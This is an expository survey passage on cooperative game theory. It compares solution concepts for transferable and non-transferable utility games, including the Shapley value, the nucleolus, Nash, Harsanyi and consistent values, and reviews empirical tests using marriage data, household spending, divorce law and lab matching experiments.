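*Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* (2013) gives an example in which a seller has one item and buyers 1 and 2 value it at 12 and 6. If the item is a house worth nothing to the seller, the core contains every sale to buyer 1 at a price from 6 to 12. The modeller needs a further rule to choose a single price. The best-known rules for TU games are the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Both rely on amounts of money, so they are hard to extend to games without payments.

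### The Shapley value

Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each receives whatever they add to the worth of the group already there. The Shapley value is a player's average payment when every order of arrival is equally likely:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over the coalitions S without player i

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

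| Order of arrival | Seller | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 1, 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Seller, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, seller, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, seller | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, seller, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, seller | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payoffs sum to v(N), they don't depend on how the players are labelled, a player who adds only their own worth to every coalition receives that worth, and a player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of their payoffs in each. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one condition can replace the last two: a player's payoff depends only on what that player adds to each coalition.

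The result can lie outside the core. It does here, because the seller and buyer 1 together receive 11 but could make 12 without buyer 2. *Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* calls it clearly undesirable to pay someone who takes no part in the sale. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, instead describes the value as evaluating, before the game is played, the payoff each player can expect. On that reading, buyer 2's payoff of 1 reflects a position that could have been worth something, and nobody has to pay it when the house is sold.

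### The nucleolus

The nucleolus starts from complaints. If a coalition S could produce v(S) and its members receive less, the difference is its dissatisfaction:

e(a, S) = v(S) − Σ aᵢ, summing over the members i of S

If a coalition's dissatisfaction is negative, its members receive more in total than they could get by acting on their own. Among the divisions of v(N) that give each player at least what that player could get alone, the nucleolus makes the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. David Schmeidler proved in 1969 that exactly one division does this. The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

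For the house, buyer 2 must therefore get 0. At a price of P, the seller and buyer 2 together get P − 6 more than the 6 they could make without buyer 1, and buyer 1 gets 12 − P more than the 0 they could make alone. The nucleolus makes the smaller of these two differences as large as possible, so the price is 9 and the payoffs are (9, 3, 0). Buyer 2's presence raises the nucleolus price from 6 to 9, even though buyer 2 gets nothing.

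### Where the comparison between people comes in

The core uses v(S) only to decide whether a coalition can block. In the three-voter game with payments, the core is empty whether option y is worth 15 or 19 to voter 3. The other two rules respond to the exact figure:

| Value of y to voter 3 | Core | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Empty | 7.5, 7.5, 5 | 8⅓, 8⅓, 3⅓ |
| 19 | Empty | 6⅚, 6⅚, 6⅓ | 7, 7, 6 |

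These rules also compare one person's money with another's. A price of 9 for the house is 3 above the lowest core price and 3 below the highest, so the seller and buyer 1 make equal concessions in dollars. If the seller is poor and the buyer is rich, those concessions may be very unequal in any other sense. The core's limits of 6 and 12 remain correct however much a dollar matters to either of them.

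Kaneko and Wooders see another difficulty with the nucleolus, which is that it compares the total dissatisfaction of groups that may differ in size. They also ask why anyone would minimise the largest complaint first. An arbitrator might do so for fairness, but it is less clear why bargainers would reach that outcome. Fairness raises another problem, because the TU model assumes that wealth has no effect on what people want, and that effect is central to fair distribution.

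The comparison is less explicit in the Shapley value. Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that the value has balanced contributions, meaning that for any two players, each one's presence changes the other's payoff by the same amount. A buyer alone with the seller would get half the gain, which is 6 for buyer 1 and 3 for buyer 2. With both buyers present, buyer 1 gets 4 and buyer 2 gets 1. Each buyer's presence lowers the other's payoff by 2, and the rule treats those losses as equal.

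Kaneko and Wooders nevertheless find the Shapley value easier to defend. A risk-neutral player who expected to arrive at a random point and collect their contribution would value the game at φᵢ, and this calculation doesn't involve anyone else's utility. But real negotiations do not work that way, and ignoring players' names does not make the result fair, because the game itself may be unfair.

### Two players: Nash's bargaining solution

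With two players and transferable utility, both rules give each player what they could get alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. Without transfers, the usual rule is the one John Nash proposed in 1950. If the players would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the reachable list that maximises

(a₁ − d₁)(a₂ − d₂)

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies in full. The outcome must be efficient, must not depend on the players' names and must not change if a player measures utility in different units. Removing options the players would not have chosen must not change the outcome either.

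The flatmates from earlier can have payoffs of (7, 3) or (2, 6), and each gets 0 if they disagree. If they can pay each other, they have 10 to share and get 5 each. If they can only draw lots, the product of their expected payoffs is largest when the first apartment has an 80% chance, which gives expected payoffs of (6, 3.6).

This solution implies a rate of exchange between the flatmates' utilities, even though multiplying one flatmate's utility numbers by ten would leave the lottery unchanged. Moving from the first apartment to the second lowers flatmate 1's utility by five units and raises flatmate 2's by three, so the two changes cancel if we weight their utilities by 3 and 5 respectively. The weighted utilities then add up to 36 for every lottery between the apartments, and the Nash solution gives each flatmate 18. The rate comes from the options available, and nobody has to judge whose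 happiness counts for more.

### Shapley's extension to games without transfers

In 1969, Shapley applied the same idea to any number of players. The resulting rule is called the Shapley NTU value, or the λ-transfer value:

1. Choose a positive weight λᵢ for each player.
2. Find the highest weighted total that each coalition can reach. This is the TU game v_λ, which also defines the inner core.
3. Compute the Shapley value of v_λ, and divide each player's share by their weight to return to the original units.
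4. Keep the result if the grand coalition can reach it without transfers. Otherwise, try different weights.

For the flatmates, weights of 3 and 5 pass, but equal weights fail because the highest total would be 10 and no lottery gives both flatmates 5.

Shapley proved that suitable weights exist under general conditions, but more than one set may work, so a game can have several values. The imagined transfers are supposed not to affect the result, since the final payoffs require none, but researchers later disputed whether this is true.

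### Roth's example

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that the extension can give results inconsistent with rational play. In the best-known example, a player alone gets 0, and each pair has one possible deal:

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | – |
| 1 and 3 | p | – | 1 − p |
| 2 and 3 | – | p | 1 − p |

Here p is above 0 and below ½. All three players together can choose any of these deals or draw lots to pick one. The player left out of a deal gets 0.

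With equal weights of 1, each pair's deal totals 1, so v_λ is 1 for every pair and for the grand coalition. A player adds 1 when arriving second and 0 when arriving first or third, so each player's Shapley value is ⅓.

It remains to check that the players can reach (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) without transfers. If p is ¼, they can choose the deal between 1 and 2 with probability 5/9 and each of the other deals with probability 2/9:

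- Player 1 gets 5/9 × ½ + 2/9 × ¼ = ⅓, and so does player 2.
- Player 3 gets 2/9 × ¾ + 2/9 × ¾ = ⅓.

For other values of p, each deal with player 3 must have probability 1/(6(1 − p)). The value therefore gives each player ⅓, and no other positive weights work.

Roth objected that players 1 and 2 can get ½ each without player 3's help, which is the most either can get in any outcome. Any chance of a deal with player 3 makes both worse off. Roth concluded that (½, ½, 0) is the only reasonable outcome, and it is also the only efficient outcome in the core.

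The problem arises at step 2, which counts the pair of players 1 and 3 as worth 1, the same as players 1 and 2, as if player 3 could give player 1 part of 1 − p in return for agreeing. If such transfers were possible, ⅓ each would be a natural answer, because any pair could split 1 however it liked. Without them, player 3 can offer no more than p. But p cancels out when the weighted payoffs are added, so the value is the same whether p is 0.49 or 0.01.

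### Shafer's example

Wayne Shafer found a similar problem in a market, also in 1980. In a simplified version, trader 1 owns a crate of bolts, trader 2 owns a crate of nuts, and trader 3 owns nothing. Traders 1 and 2 can use bolts and nuts only in equal amounts, so each one's utility is the smaller of the two quantities they hold. Trader 3 wants scrap metal and gets a utility of ½ from a crate of either.

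With equal weights, traders 1 and 2 can produce 1 together. Trader 3 can produce ½ with either of them by taking the crate, and all three can produce 1. Trader 3 therefore adds ½ when arriving second and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1/6, and the others get 5/12 each. The three can reach these payoffs by giving trader 3 a sixth of each crate.

So a trader who brings nothing leaves with a sixth of the goods. Trader 1 would gain nothing by giving trader 3 the bolts, so they have no real deal to make. Their coalition looks productive only if we imagine trader 3 paying for the bolts.

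### Aumann's axioms and defence

Aumann (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, gave the rule a foundation that does not mention weights. In Hart's summary, a rule that meets these six conditions must be the Shapley NTU value:

- **Existence.** Every game under consideration has at least one value.
- **Efficiency.** No other reachable list is better for everyone.
- **Scale.** If a player's utility is measured in different units, that player's payoff changes in proportion and nothing else changes.
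- **Conditional additivity.** If adding the values of two games gives an efficient list for the combined game, that list is a value of the combined game.
- **Irrelevant alternatives.** A value remains one if the grand coalition loses other options.
- **Unanimity.** If a TU game produces 1 when all the members of some coalition take part and 0 otherwise, those members share the 1 equally.

The theorem's axioms combine Shapley's conditions for TU games with Nash's conditions for bargaining. The weights then appear in the proof and need no interpretation of their own. Someone who dislikes the answer in Roth's example can ask which condition to give up, and conditional additivity is the least familiar of them. But the theorem assumes smooth frontiers, so it does not strictly apply to Roth's game, whose frontier has corners.

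*On the Non-transferable Utility Value* (Aumann 1985) answered the examples directly. Players 1 and 2 cannot take their deal for granted, because either might reach an agreement with player 3 first. Suppose player 3 offers player 1 a payoff of p, and player 1 thinks there is a probability q that player 2 will deal with player 3 if player 1 refuses. Refusing is worth (1 − q)/2 on average, so player 1 should accept if q is more than 1 − 2p. When p is 0.45, any risk of being left out above 10% is enough. Player 3 then has real prospects, so a value that measures prospects should give player 3 more than zero.

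Roth (1986) maintained the objection in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann (1986) wrote a rejoinder under the same title. The fear of being left out answers the objection well when p is close to ½ and the players cannot easily talk, but poorly when p is 0.01, since player 1 would have to be more than 98% sure that player 2 would settle for almost nothing. If player 2 knows that player 1 has refused and is still available, player 2 should refuse as well.

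The two sides disagree about what a value is for and about whether a rate of exchange at which nobody can trade should affect how strong a coalition is. A split of ⅓ each looks wrong as a forecast of what informed players will agree on, but for some p it is at least arguable as an estimate of their prospects before anyone knows who will meet whom. Hart, looking back at the debate in 1990, thought the truth lay somewhere in between. Roth has the better case on the rate of exchange, because if a modeller chose an NTU game precisely because player 3 cannot pay player 1, the solution should not treat that payment as possible.

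### Harsanyi's value

John Harsanyi had proposed a different extension before Shapley did. It uses dividends, which separate what a coalition adds from what its smaller coalitions could already produce. In a TU game, as *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) sets out, the dividend of a coalition T is

Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summing over the coalitions S contained in T

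Splitting each coalition's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley value. In the house sale, the dividend is 12 for the seller and buyer 1 and 6 for the seller and buyer 2. The grand coalition's dividend is −6 because there is only one house. The seller gets 6 + 3 − 2 = 7, as before.

Without transfers, Harsanyi's procedure also starts from a set of weights, but it limits every coalition to payoffs that its members can actually reach:

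1. Starting with the smallest coalitions, give all members of a coalition the same weighted dividend, on top of what they get from its smaller coalitions. Make it as large as the coalition can reach.
2. Do the same for the grand coalition, where the dividend may be negative.
3. Keep the result if no other list the grand coalition can reach has a higher weighted total.

*The Harsanyi Value* (Hart 1994) describes the outcome as egalitarian and utilitarian at the same weights, because it equalises dividends and maximises the total.

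In Roth's game with p = ¼ and equal weights, players 1 and 2 get dividends of ½ each from their deal. Players 1 and 3 get only ¼ each from theirs, because player 1 cannot get more than that. The deal between players 2 and 3 works the same way. The dividends add up to ¾ for player 1, ¾ for player 2 and ½ for player 3. This is a total of 2, but only 1 is available, so the grand coalition's dividend is −⅓ for each player.

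| Game | Shapley NTU value | Harsanyi value |
|---|---|---|
| Roth's, p = ¼ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |
| Roth's, any p between 0 and ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ − p/3, ½ − p/3, 2p/3 |
| Shafer's, simplified | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | ½, ½, 0 |

Under Harsanyi's rule, player 3's payoff shrinks as p does, and the trader who owns nothing gets nothing. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, concluded that the difficulties "disappear" under this rule. That slightly overstates the case, since player 3 still gets something in Roth's game, where Roth would give them nothing. Roth's 1980 paper criticised both rules.

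The choice between Shapley's rule and Harsanyi's can't be settled by axioms alone. Conditions on the grand coalition's payoff list single out Shapley's rule, and Hart proved that formally identical conditions on a full set of payoff lists, one for each coalition, single out Harsanyi's. Shapley's rule is easier to calculate, and Salamanca (2018) notes in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* that it began as a simplification of Harsanyi's. Hart conjectured that Shapley's rule may be better suited to games with many players because it gives less importance to intermediate coalitions.

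### Maschler and Owen's value, and a comparison of all three

Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third extension, the consistent value, which still has players arrive in random order. Each newcomer takes as much as they can while everyone already there keeps what they have, at the rate of exchange that the new group actually faces. Hart (2005), in *An Axiomatization of the Consistent Non-Transferable Utility Value*, derived the value from a condition on what players add, much like Young's for TU games.

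*A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart, 2004) compares the three rules on one simple game. The rules also give different answers in a three-player game from *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, by Ju and Vidal-Puga. Player 1 has coffee beans, player 2 has water and player 3 has sugar. Coffee needs beans and water, and only player 1 cares about sugar. With the numbers scaled up to avoid fractions, all the coffee is worth 36 to player 2. It is also worth 36 to player 1 with sugar, but only 18 without. Players 1 and 2 can therefore reach any payoffs with 2a₁ + a₂ ≤ 36, and all three can reach any with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 36. No other group can produce anything, and nobody's payoff can fall below 0.

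| Rule | Player 1 (beans) | Player 2 (water) | Player 3 (sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley NTU value | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Harsanyi value | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Consistent value | 15 | 18 | 3 |

Under Shapley's rule with equal weights, player 2 could drink all the coffee and make an imaginary transfer of utility to player 1. Players 1 and 2 are therefore worth 36 by themselves, and sugar adds nothing to that value.

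Harsanyi's rule starts from the equal split that players 1 and 2 can achieve without sugar, which is 12 each. The sugar raises the total from 24 to 36, and the three players divide the extra 12 equally.

Under the consistent value, player 3 earns something in only one of the six orders of arrival, when player 2 comes first, player 1 second and player 3 last. Player 1 takes 18 in unsweetened coffee. The sugar then makes 36 possible, which leaves 18 for player 3, or an average of 3 over the six orders. Player 1 gets 18 in that order and 36 in each of the two orders where player 1 arrives last, for an average of 15. Player 2 gets 36 in each of the three orders where player 1 arrives earlier, for an average of 18.

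If player 1 liked coffee equally well without sugar, utility would be transferable at the same rate in every coalition, and all three rules would give (18, 18, 0). Hart's minimum requirements for an NTU value are that it agree with the Shapley value under TU and with Nash's solution for two players. All three rules meet both requirements. The choice between them matters only when there are at least three players and smaller groups face different terms from the whole group. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) notes that Shapley's original conditions no longer single out one rule in such games.

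A modeller should avoid the Shapley NTU value here if they want sugar to count because players 1 and 2 cannot compensate each other. The choice between the other two depends on how the modeller thinks the players bargain. Harsanyi's *Comments on Roth's Paper* (1980) recommended analysing the bargaining as a game of moves instead of relying on a cooperative rule.

Later work has partly carried this out. In Ju and Vidal-Puga's procedure, players speak in random order and propose payoffs for every group that might form. Each later player can join an existing proposal or suggest another. If they do not all agree, the process usually starts again, but there is a small chance that it ends and each group gets what it has agreed for itself. As that chance shrinks, the average outcome approaches a Shapley NTU value. Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 1996 procedure, in which a player may have to leave while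 the others continue, leads to the consistent value. Ju and Vidal-Puga list finding a procedure for Harsanyi's value as an open question.

### The coco value: two players who can threaten and pay

All these rules take as given what each coalition can reach. Sometimes the modeller instead knows the actions available to two players and has to work out how strong each player's position is. For players who can sign binding contracts and pay each other, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai (2013) proposed the coco (cooperative–competitive) value.

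If a pair of actions gives payoffs of A to player 1 and B to player 2, they split it into a shared part, (A + B)/2 for each, and a competitive part, (A − B)/2 for player 1 and the opposite for player 2. The coco value is then

- for player 1, the highest possible shared part plus the value of the competitive game
- for player 2, the highest possible shared part minus the value of the competitive game

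The value of the competitive game is what player 1 can guarantee when player 2 tries to hold it down. Suppose an upstream farmer can leave a stream alone or divert it, while a downstream farmer chooses a crop. The upstream farmer's payoff comes first:

| | Vegetables | Grain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the stream | 2, 10 | 2, 6 |
| Divert it | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |

The best total is 12, so the shared part is 6. In the competitive game, the upstream farmer does best to divert the stream and the downstream farmer to plant grain, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The coco value is therefore (6 + 1, 6 − 1) = (7, 5). To reach it, the upstream farmer leaves the stream alone, and the downstream farmer grows vegetables and pays the upstream farmer 5.

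Threats affect the coco value even if nobody carries them out. Suppose the upstream farmer could also build a dam, which would make the payoffs (3, −3) whatever the crop. Compared with diverting the stream, the dam would cost the upstream farmer 1 and the downstream farmer 5, or 3 with vegetables planted. The competitive part rises to 3 and the coco value becomes (9, 3). This result again depends on comparing people's money, because the dam is a good threat only if the downstream farmer's losses count at the same rate as the upstream farmer's.

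Kalai and Kalai argued that, for two players with transferable utility, the main rules for bargaining with threats all lead to this value. They also derived it from conditions such as efficiency and the requirement that having more actions never hurts a player. The value does not extend easily to larger groups. Shiran Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that, with more than two players, no value can satisfy these conditions together with a mild requirement about players who have no effect on the game.

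Without side payments, the coco value loses its meaning even for two players, because they may be unable to divide the largest total, and A − B subtracts payoffs that have no common unit. Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining still applies. Each player commits to a threat, and the players then maximise the product of their gains over what they would get if the threats were carried out. For the farmers, this leads to (4, 2), with or without the dam. The upstream farmer already gets 4 by diverting the stream, and no agreement without payment can provide more, so the farmers don't plant the vegetables and lose half of the possible total.

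## Checking the choice against data and experiments

The four questions for choosing between TU and NTU are about rules and preferences, which outsiders often cannot observe. For example, public records show who married whom, but not what the spouses give each other. Researchers have therefore looked for behaviour that fits only one of the two models.

### What a table of marriages can rule out

If a researcher sorts men and women into graduates and non-graduates and finds all four possible kinds of couple, this is evidence against TU under the test in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Stable and Extremal Stable Matchings* (Echenique, Lee and colleagues, 2013). When partners can pay each other, a stable matching has the highest possible total surplus. A graduate couple and a non-graduate couple could instead form two mixed couples. If either arrangement produces more in total, the other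 cannot be part of a stable matching, so all four kinds of couple can exist only if the totals are exactly equal. The test excludes such ties because a researcher who allowed them could explain any table by assuming that every couple produces the same surplus.

Without payments, the same table can be stable if preferences run in a circle:

- Graduate men prefer graduate women.
- Graduate women prefer non-graduate men.
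- Non-graduate men prefer non-graduate women.
- Non-graduate women prefer graduate men.

A graduate man with a non-graduate wife would rather marry a graduate. But every graduate woman is either married to a non-graduate she prefers to him or already married to a graduate.

With more types of people, the same problem arises whenever a chain of marriages between types forms a cycle by leading back to its starting point. TU allows no cycles, while NTU allows at most one among any set of types linked by marriage, directly or through other types. If marriages linked two cycles, the people between them would have to prefer the partner further from each cycle, which is impossible because the partner further from one is closer to the other.

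Demuynck and Salman (2022), in *On the revealed preference analysis of stable aggregate matchings*, found that it is enough to count. For each linked set of types, TU requires fewer filled cells in the table than there are types, and NTU requires no more filled cells than types. Echenique and colleagues use this example, where each number is a count of couples:

| | Women, type 1 | Women, type 2 | Women, type 3 |
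|---|---|---|---|
| Men, type 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Men, type 2 | 0 | 22 | 41 |
| Men, type 3 | 13 | 91 | 0 |

The table has seven filled cells and six types, so it fits neither model. If the 9 were a 0, the table would have six filled cells and would fit NTU but not TU. If the 10 were also a 0, it would fit both.

Every table of couple counts that fits TU also fits NTU, so these counts can favour NTU over TU but never the reverse. A table without cycles could also arise if nobody could pay and deferred acceptance had chosen the matching.

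Demuynck and Salman applied the NTU test to 1,158 Dutch couples. Defining types by education, height and body mass index gave 47 types of men and 48 types of women. NTU allowed at most 95 of the 2,256 possible pairings of types to occur. Meeting this condition would have required discarding about 60% of the couples. Random pairings of the same people almost always did worse, so the marriages were not random. But data that fail the NTU test also fail the stricter TU test, so these data do not favour either model.

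The likely cause is the assumption that all people of one type have the same tastes and are equally attractive to others. This assumption is hard to drop, because the model can fit any table if tastes vary freely within a type.

### A test based on household spending

A couple's purchases over time can provide a more direct test. Under quasilinear utility, wealth does not affect how much heating a couple buys. If they buy 10 units at a price of 2 and later 12 units at a price of 3, with other prices unchanged, their utility cannot be quasilinear. Their utility can still be transferable under the condition of a common α, which allows a warm home to raise the value of money to both spouses by the same factor. The couple may have bought more heating because they became richer and wanted a warmer home.

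In the 2012 working-paper version of *Is utility transferable?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock applied both tests to 1,585 Spanish couples. A national survey had recorded each couple's spending on 15 kinds of goods and services for eight quarters. They treated three of these, including energy for the home, as shared. They also simulated random purchases, using budget shares drawn from the whole sample, to see how often a couple would pass the tests by chance.

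| | Quasilinear utility | Common α |
|---|---|---|
| Couples who pass | 0% | 49% |
| Random purchases that pass, on average | Almost none | 60% |
| Price error that would excuse every failure | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The 49% pass rate is weak evidence for TU, because random purchases would have passed more often than the real couples did. The failures are also weak evidence against it. If recorded prices contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1.1%, the test no longer rejects a common α for any couple. Every couple had also failed the test for quasilinear utility, but slightly larger price errors would be enough to explain those failures.

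The common-α test also assumes that α does not depend on prices, so a couple could fail it and still meet Chiappori and Gugl's more general condition. The test uses only the couple's combined purchases, so it cannot distinguish two spouses who share money from one spouse who makes all the decisions.

If tastes may differ from person to person, researchers need repeated observations of each household's spending to test transferable utility (TU) separately from stability. *Stable marriage with and without transferable utility* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2017) proves that when each household's spending is seen only once, if any preferences can explain the spending and the marriages as stable, then preferences with TU can too.

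### Estimating the gains from marriage

Most economists who estimate marriage models let people of the same type have different tastes, so the models can explain data in which every pairing of types occurs. They then infer the value of marriage from the numbers of couples and single people.

Let *a* be the average value of a marriage to the husband and *g* its average value to the wife, compared with staying single and before any payments. With c couples, m single men and w single women, three models give:

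- **Choo and Siow (2006), with payments:** a + g = ln(c/m) + ln(c/w)
- **Dagsvik and Menzel, without payments:** a + g = ln(c/(m × w))
- **Galichon and Hsieh, without payments:** c is the smaller of m × eᵃ and w × eᵍ

The logarithms come from a standard assumption about how individual tastes vary, and utility is measured relative to that variation. In Choo and Siow's model, ln(c/m) is husbands' average gain after any payments, and ln(c/w) is wives' average gain. We can infer from the counts how the spouses divide the surplus, but not how much one pays the other, because we don't know *a* and *g* separately.

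The two NTU models differ in how they treat competition for partners. Galichon and Hsieh (2018), in *A Model of Decentralized (Aggregate) Matching Without Transfers*, give the example of one taxi driver and two identical passengers, where a ride is worth 1 to the driver and 1 to the passenger. If prices are flexible, the passengers bid the fare up to 1, which leaves the driver with 2 and both passengers with 0. In Gale and Shapley's model, one passenger gets 1 and the other gets 0. Galichon and Hsieh instead assume that the passengers queue or fight for the taxi until neither has anything to gain, so the driver gets 1 and the passengers waste the other 1.

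To compare the models, suppose there are 80 couples, 20 single men and 40 single women. In Galichon and Hsieh's model, also suppose that marriage without waiting is worth 1.39 to each spouse, which fits these counts. Women outnumber men, so women wait, which lowers the value of marriage by 0.69 for each woman who marries. The last three columns of the table give the number of couples after a change in policy, where the benefit is worth 0.69 to each person who receives it.

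| Model | What the counts imply | Benefit for husbands | Benefit for wives | 40 more women arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and Siow | a + g = 2.08 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Dagsvik and Menzel | a + g = −2.30 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Galichon and Hsieh | a is at least 1.39, g is at least 0.69, and one of these is exact | 89 | 80 | 80 |

With payments between spouses, it makes no difference which spouse receives a benefit, because couples can bargain over it. In Galichon and Hsieh's model, a benefit for wives makes women willing to wait longer, until the extra waiting uses up the whole benefit. Adding more women to that model would lengthen the queue without producing more marriages. With payments, the additional women would lead women to offer men better terms, and some of the single men would accept.

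All three models fit the original counts exactly, so a researcher cannot choose between them with data from a single market. A reform or a wave of migration would help test Galichon and Hsieh's model but would be much less useful for telling the other two apart. In Dagsvik and Menzel's formula, as in Choo and Siow's, only the sum of *a* and *g* matters. Evidence that a benefit has the same effect whichever spouse receives it would therefore not prove that spouses make transfers to each other.

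If every count were halved, the estimates in the first and third rows would not change, but the Dagsvik–Menzel estimate would rise by 0.69. Comparing marriage rates in large and small towns with a similar mix of people could therefore also help to tell the formulas apart, provided that people in both value marriage equally.

### Divorce law as a test

The Becker–Coase claim, named after Gary Becker and Ronald Coase, is that changing who may end a marriage should not affect the divorce rate. Suppose staying married is worth 10 to a husband and 4 to his wife, and divorce would give each of them 6. If both must consent to a divorce, the wife would have to pay the husband at least 4 to agree, but she would gain only 2 from the divorce. If either may leave, the husband can pay her 3 to stay, which gives them 7 each. They stay married under both laws because marriage has the higher total, 14 against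 12.

If the spouses cannot transfer utility, the law decides whether they divorce. The husband refuses when his consent is required, and the wife leaves when it is not.

Many American states began to allow unilateral divorce around 1970, which gave economists a way to test the claim. In 1986, Elizabeth Peters used a survey of women in different states and found no effect on divorce. In 1998, Leora Friedberg followed state divorce rates over time and concluded that the reforms accounted for 17% of the rise in divorce rates between 1968 and 1988. In 2006, Justin Wolfers found that divorce rose sharply after the reforms, but that the rise reversed within about a decade.

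For couples who were already married, the temporary rise is evidence against the claim. But the claim also assumes that spouses can bargain without cost and that each knows what the other would accept, so the rise does not show that their utility was non-transferable. For example, a husband who does not realise that his wife is about to leave will not offer her anything to stay.

The later fall does not support the claim either, because people who marry after a reform can take it into account. In a matching model that Chiappori helped to develop, a law that gives wives more property on divorce benefits women who are already married, but women who marry after it passes gain nothing overall because they receive less during the marriage in return. A similar adjustment could make the effects of unilateral divorce fade, whether or not utility is transferable.

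*The Becker-Coase Theorem Reconsidered* (Chiappori, Iyigun and Weiss, 2015) shows that a change in divorce law can affect the divorce rate even if bargaining is free and utility is transferable during marriage. For the law to have no effect, utility must also be transferable after divorce, and the rate at which people would trade private goods for shared ones must not depend on whether they are married. Divorce often breaks these conditions because it changes how people consume goods such as a home. The law then has no effect only under strict quasilinear utility. Otherwise, it can move the divorce rate in either direction.

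For example, suppose a couple has 100 to spend, and each spouse's utility is the quality of their home times their own money. Their shared home has quality 2, so their payoffs total 200 however they divide the money. If they divorce, the wife keeps the home, the husband rents one of quality 1, and each gains 30 in utility because they stop quarrelling. A unit of money is then worth 2 to her and 1 to him, so their total payoff depends on how the money is divided. The table shows two couples in this position, with the wife's payoff first. Each couple can agree on terms for a divorce, but if one spouse leaves without the other's consent, a court divides the money.

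| | Payoffs in marriage | Money the court would give the wife | Payoffs on the court's terms | If both must consent | If either may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple 1 | 100, 100 | 50 | 130, 80 | Stay married | Divorce |
| Couple 2 | 120, 80 | 30 | 90, 100 | Divorce | Stay married |

In couple 1, the wife cannot afford to buy her husband's consent, because making him as well off as before would take 70 of the money and reduce her own payoff to 90. If she can leave without his consent, he would have to give her a payoff of 130 to keep her. That would leave him with 70, which is less than the 80 he gets from the divorce.

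The spouses in couple 2 would both gain from a divorce in which she takes 48 of the money, which gives her 126 and him 82. But if either may leave, the husband can get 100 on the court's terms, so he will no longer accept 82. A divorce that gives him 100 gives her at most 90. If they stay married and divide their money differently, she can get 95 and he can get 105.

### Matching markets in the laboratory

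In an experiment, researchers can set the surplus of every pair and watch people bargain over it. *Paying to Match* (Agranov, Dianat and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 sessions with 192 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each side of a market had three people, one of low, one of middle and one of high type. Anyone could propose a match and a division of the pair's surplus to someone on the other side, and people could leave a partner for a better offer. A market normally closed after 30 seconds without activity. Each participant played ten markets for money.

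The researchers used two tables of surpluses. In both, a higher type always produces more with any given partner:

| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 8 | 8 |
| Low and middle | 16 | 32 |
| Low and high | 24 | 56 |
| Middle and middle | 32 | 48 |
| Middle and high | 48 | 64 |
| High and high | 72 | 72 |

In version 1, the total surplus is highest when like matches with like. In version 2, it is highest when each high type matches with a low type and the middle types match with each other, which produces 160 instead of 128. If pairs had to split their surplus in fixed proportions, like would match with like in both versions. Version 2 therefore shows whether people use payments to reach a different matching.

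In half the sessions, everyone knew all the surpluses. In the others, participants knew only the three amounts they could produce, not which partner would produce which.

| Version | Information | Markets with the efficient matching | Markets with a stable outcome | Stable if gains of up to 5 tokens ($0.50) do not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 94% | 78% | 93% |
| 1 | Partial | 84% | 54% | 78% |
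| 2 | Full | 73% | 14% | 58% |
| 2 | Partial | 39% | 3% | 19% |

With full information in version 2, 73% of markets reached the matching that TU predicts, and only 1% matched like with like. The TU model was therefore good at predicting who matched with whom, but much worse at predicting how they divided the surplus. For the matching in version 2 to be stable, high types must get more than half of what they produce with a low type. If each mixed pair split its 56 equally, two high types would get 28 each, but they could leave their partners and produce 72 together. In version 1, pairs can split equally without making the matching unstable.

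Agranov and colleagues found that in version 2, high types often paired up early and stayed together, which kept the market from reaching the efficient matching. By the end, most participants with partial information had learned what they could produce with each partner, but they still missed profitable offers. The researchers suggest that people stopped searching once they had a payoff they considered good enough. A modeller who uses TU for a market with few participants should therefore trust the predicted matching more than the predicted payoffs, and trust both less when people know little about each other.

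Experiments suggest that people often reach stable outcomes when they cannot make payments. Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2025) let participants make offers freely in markets where everyone knew everyone's preferences. Most markets ended in a stable matching. When a market had several stable matchings, participants most often reached one in the middle rather than the one best for either side. The size of the payoffs also affected which stable matching they reached, although in theory only rankings determine which matchings are stable. In a 2020 experiment by Pais, Pintér and Veszteg, also without payments, hiding people's preferences from each other led to more offers but did not make outcomes less stable or less efficient.

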